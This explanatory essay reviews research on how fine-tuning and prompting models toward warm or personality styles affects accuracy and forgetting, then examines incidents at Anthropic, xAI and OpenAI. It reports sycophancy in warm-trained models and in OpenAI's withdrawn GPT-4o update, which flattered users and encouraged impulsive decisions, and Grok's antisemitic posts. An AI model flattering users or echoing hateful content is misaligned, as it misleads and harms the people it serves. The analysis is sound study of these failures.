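When fine-tuning gives a model a new style, any loss of accuracy lasts as long as the developer keeps that version, whereas a developer can delete a persona prompt or a word limit. Two studies from 2026 measured this loss and reached different conclusions. In one, models trained to be warm made more factual errors. In the other, small models trained towards a personality type scored almost the same as before on standard benchmarks, while a short personality prompt lowered scores more.

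### Training models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. Their training data came from 1,617 conversations in ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users donated. They took equal numbers from six kinds of request, such as factual, creative and technical ones, so that the models would not learn to be warm about only one kind of task.

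GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in these conversations to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user. The researchers instructed it to keep the meaning and facts the same, and they checked 50 rewrites against the originals. SFT on these replies should therefore have taught the models a warmer tone without introducing new errors.

To measure warmth, the researchers used an older model, GPT-2, to compare how likely a reply would be after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off. The researchers therefore compared each starting model with the version trained for two passes, which human raters also found warmer.

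The models answered 500 questions from each of TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exams, reworded as questions about a relative), and 125 from Disinfo (conspiracy theories and other disinformation). They wrote ordinary replies, and GPT-4o judged whether these were correct. The researchers compared a sample of its judgements with human ones.

Errors rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The starting models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. In a regression that adjusted for model and task, the average rise was 7.43 points. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or conditions, since it is well above this average.

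The researchers also added to each question a sentence that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much was at stake. In another set of tests, the user proposed a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the starting models.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors of the warm models, in points |
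|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.43 |
| High or low stakes | 7.42 |
| A relationship with the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference (one kind of relationship) | 5.24 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness (one kind of emotion) | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate regression, in which the gap was 6.8 points for questions with neither an emotion nor a false belief. Anger, happiness and closeness did not significantly change the gap.

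These results partly support the explanation that a style's aims can conflict with accuracy. A false belief widened the gap by about 4 points, as that explanation predicts, but a gap of about 7 points remained without one. Errors also rose on trivia questions, which give a model no opinion to agree with.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human conversations that models learn from. A model that learns to write like a comforting friend may therefore also learn to imitate that friend's inaccuracies. This resembles the explanation that a persona makes a model imitate a less reliable author, though the study did not test it directly.

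### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning on any data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested the warm models on MMLU and GSM8K. Scores barely changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. MMLU includes medical questions, so most of the models probably still had the knowledge they failed to use on MedQA.

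One possible reason is that a multiple-choice test leaves little room for a warm reply. This cannot be the whole reason, because the models wrote out their reasoning on GSM8K and did no worse on it. Ibrahim and colleagues do not settle which features of a task cause the loss.

The warm models also wrote shorter replies, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter replies contained more errors. But each extra 100 characters went with an error rate only 0.32 points lower, so the 143-character difference accounts for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found that the error rate rose by 6.99 points.

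The most informative control used the same conversations to train three of the models to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above those of the starting models to 13 points below. They made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was significant in 79% of conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), tested coldness on only two models, neither of them GPT-4o.

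Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not cause the loss by itself. The cold models are also evidence against the idea that any move away from the default style lowers accuracy. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not measure how far each version moved. Assistants usually answer factual questions fairly neutrally, so a cold style may be closer to the default than a warm one. Ibrahim and colleagues also acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

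Finally, they gave the same three models a system prompt with the warmth instructions that GPT-4o had followed when rewriting the training replies. Accuracy fell again, by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 3.1 70B when the user stated a false belief. The effect was weaker than with training and varied more between models and tasks.

### Training small models towards a personality

In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared training and prompting on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their benchmark, SPACE, uses the "Thinking" (logic and consistency) and "Feeling" (empathy and personal values) types of the Myers–Briggs personality questionnaire.

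Instead of SFT, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. In each of 12,159 pairs, one answer suited the Thinking type and the other the Feeling type, and the target personality determined which one the training should prefer. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the starting model, DPO minimises

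−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is a number the developer chooses. The bracket measures how much more the model now favours the preferred answer than it did at the start. When β is large, a modest change is enough to make the loss small. Liu and colleagues set β to 1, so a bracket of 3 brings the loss down to about 0.05. With β at 0.1, the bracket would have to reach 30. They also stopped training when the loss levelled off, so their method did little to push the models far from where they started.

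Each prompt contained a one-sentence request for a Thinking or Feeling preference, followed by the instruction to "Apply it silently and follow the task's required output format exactly." The table shows percentage-point changes in accuracy on ARC-Easy (multiple-choice school science questions) and BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage).

| Model and personality | ARC-Easy, trained | ARC-Easy, prompted | BoolQ, trained | BoolQ, prompted |
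|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, Thinking | −0.55 | −3.70 | −2.25 | −0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling | −0.15 | −5.65 | +1.65 | +0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Thinking | −0.20 | −1.95 | +0.30 | −0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, Feeling | −0.10 | −2.00 | −0.85 | −0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Thinking | −0.05 | −0.85 | +0.20 | −4.05 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Feeling | −0.15 | −1.35 | −0.20 | −3.85 |

With GSM8K and a fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, training produced 24 changes, 22 of them smaller than 1.2 points. Only one of the 24 was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, compared with seven of the 18 changes from prompting.

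The GSM8K part of this result is weak. Qwen2.5 7B scored only 15.5% before any change, while the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored 79.2%, so Qwen's scores can hardly reflect its mathematical ability. For Llama 3.2 3B, the researchers counted a reply as correct if any number in it matched the answer. In a second evaluation, which accepted only the last number, the Feeling version of this model fell from 78% to 13% and the Thinking version from 79% to 35%. The stricter rule widened the gap between the two versions from about 1 point to 22, but this may be due to how their replies end rather than to their arithmetic.

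Training had a large effect on another test, Circa, in which the model interprets indirect answers, such as when someone invited to go dancing replies that they have an early flight. Llama 3.2 3B got 59% right before training, 71% after Thinking training and 24% after Feeling training. The Feeling version called 72% of the replies unclear, up from 24%. Liu and colleagues describe this as a change in preference, not capability, but a user who needs the right interpretation would notice the 35-point drop either way.

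On another test, where the same model had to judge whether a speaker believed a statement, Feeling training instead raised its accuracy from 48% to 55%. It hurt the other three models on that test too, so the benefit did not generalise.

### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies found that training barely changed scores on standard benchmarks but clearly changed answers that required judgement or conversation. They rank training and prompting differently because Ibrahim and colleagues compared the methods on conversational questions, while Liu and colleagues compared them on benchmarks. The main results of the warmth study include no MMLU or GSM8K scores for prompted models, so they cannot be used to check the ranking in SPACE.

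The strength of the change also differed. Qwen2.5 7B chose the Feeling answer to 22 of 46 items on a personality questionnaire. Training raised this to 26, and the prompt raised it to 44. Prompting may have reduced accuracy more in SPACE partly because it changed the model more. In the warmth study, SFT continued until warmth had nearly stopped rising, and nothing in its objective kept the model close to its starting point.

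The added text may also have caused some of the loss from prompting, as with the names and favourite colours that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested. The trained versions answered the benchmark questions without it, which gave training an advantage in this comparison.

Training and prompting produced different personalities. On Circa, Feeling training made all four models call more replies unclear, while the Feeling prompt made all four call fewer unclear. Llama 3.2 3B called 24% of replies unclear at the start, 72% after training and 6% with the prompt. The training pairs evidently taught the models to withhold judgement, although the prompt contained no instruction to do this.

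A fair comparison would adjust the training and the prompt until readers could not tell which replies were warmer, then test both versions on the same benchmarks and conversational questions. Without such a comparison, neither study is good evidence that one method is generally safer.

Prompts are also an unreliable way to undo a trained style. Liu and colleagues gave each trained model a prompt for the opposite personality and made 138 comparisons with the starting model. The trained shift kept its direction in 74% of them. This figure overstates how well the shift persisted, because it includes cases with no shift, and a kept shift could be much smaller than before. The shift reversed in the other 26%, so a prompt that reverses a trained tendency on one task may fail to do so on another.

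### How much fine-tuning makes models forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns something new. The warm models show little of it on benchmarks, but fine-tuning for a narrow task can cause far more. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Sixteen were popular mathematics and coding models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the team trained the other three to estimate the nutritional content of meals.

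Fine-tuning greatly improved the target skills. For example, the mathematics models' scores on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 11% to 56%. But scores for general abilities fell by 33.2 points on average. IFEval scores dropped from 71% to 53% in the mathematics models and from 75% to 45% in the coding models.

The largest losses were in the nutrition models, which were fine-tuned on English meal descriptions and answers in a fixed format. When a meal description was in another language, the original models replied in that language 77% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 2% of the time. One fine-tuned model responded to "Hello, world!" with a figure for carbohydrates. Excluding the two measures for nutrition models, the average loss on the remaining nine was about 24 points.

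Many of these failures look like rigid habits rather than lost knowledge. For example, a model that answers in English may still know French. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that had seemed lost. A developer who sees a drop in performance after training a new style should therefore try both before concluding that the model can no longer do the task.

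### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting. They trained Qwen2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, with either SFT or RL, and varied settings such as the learning rate across dozens of runs. They tested the trained models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting. SFT showed the same trade-off in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

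The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on prompts from the new task:

average over new-task prompts x of KL( π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x) )

A developer can calculate this number during training without choosing which of the model's many old abilities to test. In the language models, a simple curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

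To test the idea more thoroughly, the researchers built ParityMNIST, a task small enough for hundreds of training runs. The network sees an image of a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if the image shows an even one, or any odd digit if it shows an odd one. For a handwritten 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Very different distributions of answers can therefore be equally accurate, as with open questions to a chatbot.

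They first trained a small network on this task and on recognising items of clothing. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. In one SFT version, the example answer was 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. In the RL version, the network received a reward for any correct answer.

A worked example shows why the choice of example answers matters. Suppose the starting network sees a 4 and gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%, so it is right 90% of the time. Two new distributions would make it right every time:

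| Distribution after training | Probability of each even digit | KL from the starting network |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 0 | 100% for 0, none for the others | ln(1/0.18) = 1.71 nats |
| Keep the old proportions | 20% each | ln(0.2/0.18) = 0.11 nats |

The table puts the new distribution first in the KL formula because the other order gives an infinite value when one of the new probabilities falls to zero. With the new distribution first, KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the experiment, accounting for 93% of the variation instead of 96%. The size of the change in the network's parameters accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how the researchers measured it, and the change in its activations for 52% to 55%.

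The second distribution in the table is the ideal SFT target, since it is perfectly accurate and as close as possible to the starting network. If distance determines forgetting, SFT on answers drawn from it should cause less forgetting than RL. It did, and the network kept more knowledge of clothing than with any other method in the experiment. SFT on the answers of an RL-trained network also caused no more forgetting than RL. How much a model forgets therefore seems to depend more on the answers it is trained on than on the training algorithm.

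### Why learning from its own outputs moves a model less

SFT and this kind of RL differ in where their replies come from and how much weight each one gets:

SFT loss = − average of ln π(y|x), over replies y from an outside source

RL loss = − average of A(x, y) ln π(y|x), over replies y from the model itself

The advantage A(x, y) is higher for replies that score better than the model's other replies to the same prompt. SFT raises the probability of the phrases in an outside reply, even if the model would almost never write them. RL can only reinforce replies that the model already produces sometimes.

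Sampling many replies from a model and keeping only the correct ones gives each correct reply y probability π₀(y)/π₀(S), where π₀ is the starting model's distribution and S is the set of correct replies. The correct replies stay in the same proportion to one another. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other perfectly accurate distribution is closer to the starting model in KL divergence, computed with the new distribution first. The distance is −ln π₀(S), or 0.69 nats for a model that starts out right half the time. They also prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at the closest perfectly accurate solution, but only under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

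RL also differs from SFT in lowering the probability of bad replies, which might have explained why it forgets less. To check, the researchers compared RL and SFT with two other methods on the chemistry questions. An RL method that learned only from the model's own correct replies forgot as little as ordinary RL. A method that learned from outside examples of both good and bad replies forgot about as much as SFT. RL therefore forgot less because it trained on the model's own replies.

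### A competing account

Chen and colleagues found the same advantage for RL in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on IFEval, MMLU or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, then tested it on the other tasks, harder mathematics and safety. The table gives gains on the trained task and average losses on the others, in percentage points. Negative losses are slight improvements.

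| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | RL gain | RL loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

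Their explanation concerns the trained model's distance from the ideal model for the new task, not its distance from the starting model. SFT minimises KL(ideal‖model), which penalises the model for giving low probability to anything the ideal model would write. RL minimises KL(model‖ideal), which penalises the model for writing things the ideal model would not. The usual view is that RL should forget more, because its objective lets the model concentrate on one kind of answer and abandon the rest.

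Chen and colleagues use bell curves to show why this can be wrong. In their ideal distribution, one peak represents old knowledge and another represents the new task. A model with only one peak must move it from the old position to reach the new one, and RL then forgets slightly more than SFT, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old peak against 0.64. If the model starts with two peaks, RL moves the spare one to the new task and leaves the old one almost intact, while SFT takes probability from the old peak to cover the new one and loses 0.12 of the overlap. A language model that already writes in many ways is presumably closer to the two-peak case, but two bell curves are a very simple picture of it.

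The two accounts conflict most clearly over SFT on a model's own correct replies. Chen and colleagues had each starting model write a set of replies once, removed the wrong ones and trained the model on the rest. According to Shenfeld and colleagues' proof, this is the perfectly accurate target closest to the starting model, so training on it should cause little forgetting, but it caused severe forgetting. Chen and colleagues also write that the link between KL and forgetting "does not always hold in our setting".

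This does not refute the link, because a model trained toward a good target can still end up far from it. Two passes over a limited set of replies at a high learning rate could make the model copy those replies and move much further than the target required. The two teams disagree about whether KL explains forgetting in general or only in some settings, but they agree that training on fresh replies from the current model does less harm.

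### Ways to reduce the loss

Full RL takes a lot of compute because the model must keep generating new replies. Chen and colleagues tested a method that needs less, in which the model generates new replies before each pass through the data and is then trained on the correct ones with SFT. This method matched or beat ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no forgetting. Lowering the learning rate of ordinary SFT also reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the target task, even with more passes.

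To train a warm style, a developer could have the model write several replies to each prompt and keep those that are both warm and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but they tested neither remedy. A style trained with RL can also spread beyond where the developer wants it, as OpenAI found with its Nerdy personality.

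Tang and colleagues propose a way to recover the general ability that a model has lost in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model answers first. The original model then receives the question and this answer, with an instruction to rely on the answer unless it contains concrete errors. On average, this kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general ability. The method doesn't require access to the parameters, but both models must run for every reply.

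The method would probably fail to produce a new style, because the original model writes the final text in its own style. It might work to have the original model answer first and the fine-tuned model rewrite the answer, as reformatting finished answers did for Lee and colleagues, but a model trained to be warm might still soften a correction when rewriting it.

### Does the law apply to styles?

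Shenfeld and colleagues studied tasks with right answers, and they say it is unknown how the largest models behave or what happens with more varied kinds of writing. Their law might still apply to style, because training a model to be warm also changes its output distribution and uses the same parameters that hold its other abilities.

There are two reasons to doubt that it would apply unchanged. The first is that KL divergence also counts harmless changes in wording, and a style can require many of them. If one in 20 of a model's ordinary replies is warm enough, a version that is always warm enough must have a KL divergence from the original of at least ln 20, or 3.0 nats, per reply. That is over four times the minimum for training a model to always get a task right when it already does so half the time, yet most of the divergence could come from greetings and kind remarks. The warm models'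 nearly unchanged MMLU and GSM8K scores are consistent with this.

The direction of the change may also matter as much as its size. Training models to be warm increased their errors, but training them to be cold did not. KL divergence could not explain this difference if the warm and cold models were equally far from their starting points, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not report the distances.

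An experiment could settle this by training one model in several styles, such as warm, cold, legal and pirate, each at several strengths. It would use three training methods: fine-tuning on rewrites by another model, fine-tuning on the model's own replies filtered for style and correctness, and RL with a reward for style. For every version, the researchers would measure KL divergence from the starting model on ordinary prompts, then test accuracy on standard benchmarks and on conversational questions with and without a false belief. They would also ask each version to answer in its old style to see whether any lost accuracy returns.

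If the results for all the styles fell on one curve, KL would predict how much training in a style harms the model's performance, as it does for training on a new task. But if warm versions made more errors than cold ones at the same KL, developers would have to test each style separately, even when the trained model stayed close to the original.

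## What happened when companies changed live products

Outside researchers mostly test small or older models, because they can download and retrain them. Companies change much stronger models in products that millions of people use, and they sometimes publish what went wrong. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have published five such accounts of changes made between April 2025 and July 2026. The accounts provide evidence about leading models and real users, but the companies chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot check most of the measurements. Only one of the changes to a prompt or a trained style, the word limit that Anthropic added to Claude Code, came with a measured drop in a capability score.

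### The word limit in Claude Code

Claude Code works on a programming task in many steps. The model writes some text, makes a tool call (such as a request to run a command or edit a file), reads the result and continues. The April 2026 instruction limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and the final reply to 100 words. Only the limit on the final reply had an exception for tasks that needed more detail.

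Anthropic added the line to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy. Staff started adjusting Claude Code a few weeks before the model's release. They also trained the model to be briefer and changed how the product displayed its reasoning. They tested the line for several weeks, found no regression in the evaluations they ran, and released it with the model on 16 April.

Anthropic discovered the loss while investigating complaints, which users had been making since early March, that Claude had become worse. Staff removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did (an ablation) and used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. One of these evaluations showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

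An ablation is good evidence of cause because the model, the tasks and the rest of the prompt stay the same, so any difference in score must come from the missing line or from chance. Chance is hard to rule out here because Anthropic does not name the evaluation or give the number of tasks, and a company that runs many evaluations should expect a few scores to fall by chance. The drop appeared in two models, which makes chance less likely. It is also unclear whether 3% means percentage points or a relative drop. A score of 60% would fall to 57% in the first case and 58.2% in the second.

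Anthropic writes that the line was harmful in combination with other prompt changes, which the company does not describe. The same line might therefore be less harmful in another prompt. The line also affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, although Anthropic wrote it to address a tendency of Opus 4.7.

The company does not explain why a limit on visible text made the model worse at coding. The instruction did not mention hidden reasoning, but the model may have shortened that too. The text between tool calls may also serve as working notes. A model that writes down why a test failed can reread the note twenty steps later, and 25 words may be too few for a useful one. Keeping to the limit could also have interfered with the task. Testing the two limits separately would help, because a loss caused entirely by the 25-word limit would favour the explanation about notes. There is little reason to think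 the instruction took the models out of distribution, because short messages are common in ordinary text and programmers' notes.

### Two other faults in the same weeks

Anthropic traced the complaints of that spring to three changes. Only the word limit concerned style.

| Change | In effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
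| Bug that deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how long the model thinks. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained. Anthropic added notices explaining the setting, but most people left it at medium, and the company then reversed the change.

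The bug affected people who returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume, but it did so again on every later turn. The model continued to edit code without any record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. Staff needed more than a week to find the cause.

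Anthropic had fixed both faults by 10 April and introduced the word limits on 16 April, so complaints from March are no evidence about brevity. Complaints from after 16 April are ambiguous because the limits arrived with a new model. The ablation is therefore the only good evidence that the limits did harm.

### Removing most of Claude Code's prompt

Three months later, Anthropic made a much larger change in the opposite direction. According to *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), by Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar, the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. In an interview published by Willison (2026), *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Shihipar and a colleague, Cat Wu, said that the shorter prompt also applies to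 Opus 4.8, while older models keep the full one.

One reason for the cut was that instructions contradicted each other. When staff read transcripts of their own work with Claude Code, they found single requests that included instructions both to leave documentation as appropriate and to add no comments. Such instructions can come from the system prompt, the user, or skills, which are files of guidance for particular jobs. Anthropic says the model can generally work out what the user wants, but has to think more carefully to do it. Competition between instructions also seemed to explain why models with assigned roles broke formatting rules.

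Other rules were usually right but sometimes wrong. The old prompt told the model to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. This was bad advice for very complex code, or for a user who liked detailed comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the comments, naming and idiom of the surrounding code. Wu gave the example of an instruction to always verify changes to a user interface, which makes sense for a redesigned page but not when someone only wants a quick change to its wording. Wu recommended softening each instruction until it is true in every case, because the model receives the system prompt with every request.

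Anthropic also removed many examples. Shihipar says that examples of tool use confine newer models to a certain range of approaches, because the models are more creative than the examples. The team now tries to make the tool itself clear. For instance, if the items on a to-do list can only be pending, in progress or completed, these options already suggest how to use the list. According to Shihipar in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, early models needed short prompts with many examples, prompts grew as models got better at understanding them, and now prompts are shrinking again.

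These reasons are plausible, but Anthropic has not published ablations that test them separately. It removed rules, examples and repetitions together, so it's unclear from the overall result which removals mattered. The models also lost less than 80% of their guidance, because Anthropic moved its advice on code review and verification into skills that the model can load when needed, and its instructions for using tools into the tools' descriptions. In some tasks, the model may still read much of the text removed from the system prompt.

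The result doesn't prove that a shorter prompt makes the model better. Suppose the short prompt scored 0.4 points below the long one, with a margin of error of 2 points. The team could truthfully report no measurable loss, but the real effect could be anywhere from a 2.4-point loss to a 1.6-point gain. Anthropic gives neither the scores nor the margin. Its tests of the word limits had also shown no regression for weeks, until staff ran a broader set of tests and found one.

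Coding evaluations can also miss things that users care about. Wu told Willison that the team does not have "complete confidence" that a prompt change improves the output. The team first tests whether Claude fixes bugs and makes the right decisions. It is adding tests for behaviour that irritates people, such as finishing two parts of a five-part job and asking whether to continue, but Wu said these tests do not yet cover everything.

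A shorter prompt can still be worthwhile if accuracy stays the same, because the model has less text to process. In its guidance for GPT-5.6, quoted by Willison, OpenAI reports that leaner system prompts raised scores on coding-agent evaluations by roughly 10–15% and reduced the number of tokens by 41–66%. These figures come from a sample of internal runs, and OpenAI does not say there whether the prompts differed in anything besides length.

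The benefit probably depends on the model. Shihipar writes that older models often wrote incorrect comments without the strict rule, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong.

### The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's posts

Prompt text had a far more visible effect on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can bring Grok into a thread by typing "@grok". On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without provocation, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

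xAI published an explanation later that week. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, it had updated some of the code that prepares Grok's input, and the update accidentally added a set of old instructions. They remained active for 16 hours, until xAI switched Grok off on X the next afternoon. The full statement appears on the web page *groks instructies*. The instructions told Grok to be extremely skeptical, not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, and to leave out links and citations, among other things.

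xAI then ran ablations to find the lines responsible, and blamed three. The first told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the last asked for an engaging reply, written as a human would write it. In the passage of the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI says that these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values in some circumstances. They also made it reinforce opinions that users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

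The effect of the seemingly harmless line about tone depends on the thread. It would make Grok chatty when replying to a question about football, but after a series of antisemitic posts it amounts to an instruction to write another one. Lu and colleagues found that a user's latest message explained most of the variation in where a model's next reply fell on the Assistant Axis. An instruction to match the user's tone should strengthen that influence.

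Grok's posts were far from an assistant's usual style, but similar text exists online and may well have been in its pretraining data. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the posts were unsurprising because language models start out with unfiltered data from the internet (*Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). If Hall is right, the new instructions made Grok more likely to produce a kind of text it had already learned.

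Early reports focused on a different instruction, which xAI had added to Grok's public system prompt the previous weekend. It told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI removed this line on 8 July, so it was probably active at the same time as the accidental additions. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, doubted that it was the cause and told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was a more likely explanation than a system prompt. Messing spoke before xAI's statement, though, and could not have considered the accidental instructions.

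xAI says that the faulty update was independent of the underlying language model, which counts against Messing's explanation if it is true. The weekend line also seems unlikely to have been enough by itself. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* links that line to the posts, but also reports that xAI restored a prompt allowing politically incorrect answers on 15 July. If such a line were sufficient, the posts should have returned, and The Decoder mentions no second outbreak.

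The Decoder describes a test in which New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By the 11 July version, the answers had moved to the right on more than half of the questions, though they still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. This supports the general claim that a few lines of prompt can shift what Grok writes, but The Decoder reports no test of the lines that xAI blamed.

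The evidence against those lines therefore comes from xAI's own ablations, for which the company published no numbers or sample replies. Readers can't tell whether each line was harmful alone or only in combination. Removing any one line would have stopped the posts if Grok needed all three to produce them, but would have changed little if each line was enough. After deleting all three, xAI tested Grok again on simulations of the threads that had triggered the posts. This is a useful check because only the instructions changed, but it can't show which lines were responsible either.

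xAI says that before it releases a new model on X, it tests Grok with its special system prompt against the range of personas found on the network. It does not say whether it ran such tests on the 7 July code update. Even if it did, a test of the intended prompt would have missed text that other software added later.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released a bad update to GPT-4o despite having had some warning. The update changed the model itself, so it affected ChatGPT's default style rather than adding an optional one. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* states that the aim was to make the default personality more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

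A few days later, OpenAI gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among other things. One change added a reinforcement learning reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

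A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user proposes a bad plan, and the model can either correct the user or flatter them. The main reward gives the correction 0.8 and the flattery 0.6. A developer then adds two new rewards, each with 15% of the total weight. Both give the correction 0.3 and the flattery 0.9.

| Rewards in use | Score of the correction | Score of the flattery |
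|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main reward and one new reward | 0.725 | 0.645 |
| Main reward and both new rewards | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Training still favours the correction when either new reward is added alone, but it favours flattery when both are added, even though the main reward has not changed and still has 70% of the weight.

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. A small number of users received the new version in an A/B test and seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might cause, rather than for a model that agrees with a vulnerable user.

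None of OpenAI's checks before the release specifically measured sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the A/B test results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

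The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn good ones. If users tend to approve of flattery, the same bias would affect both the training and the test. Good results would then show that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It had expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt as a quick way to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

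The update as a whole almost certainly caused the sycophancy, which appeared with the new version. OpenAI describes the earlier version as more balanced. Restoring it reversed all the changes at once, so the rollback doesn't show which of them was responsible. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and did not publish results from versions trained with the new reward or any of the other changes left out. It also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

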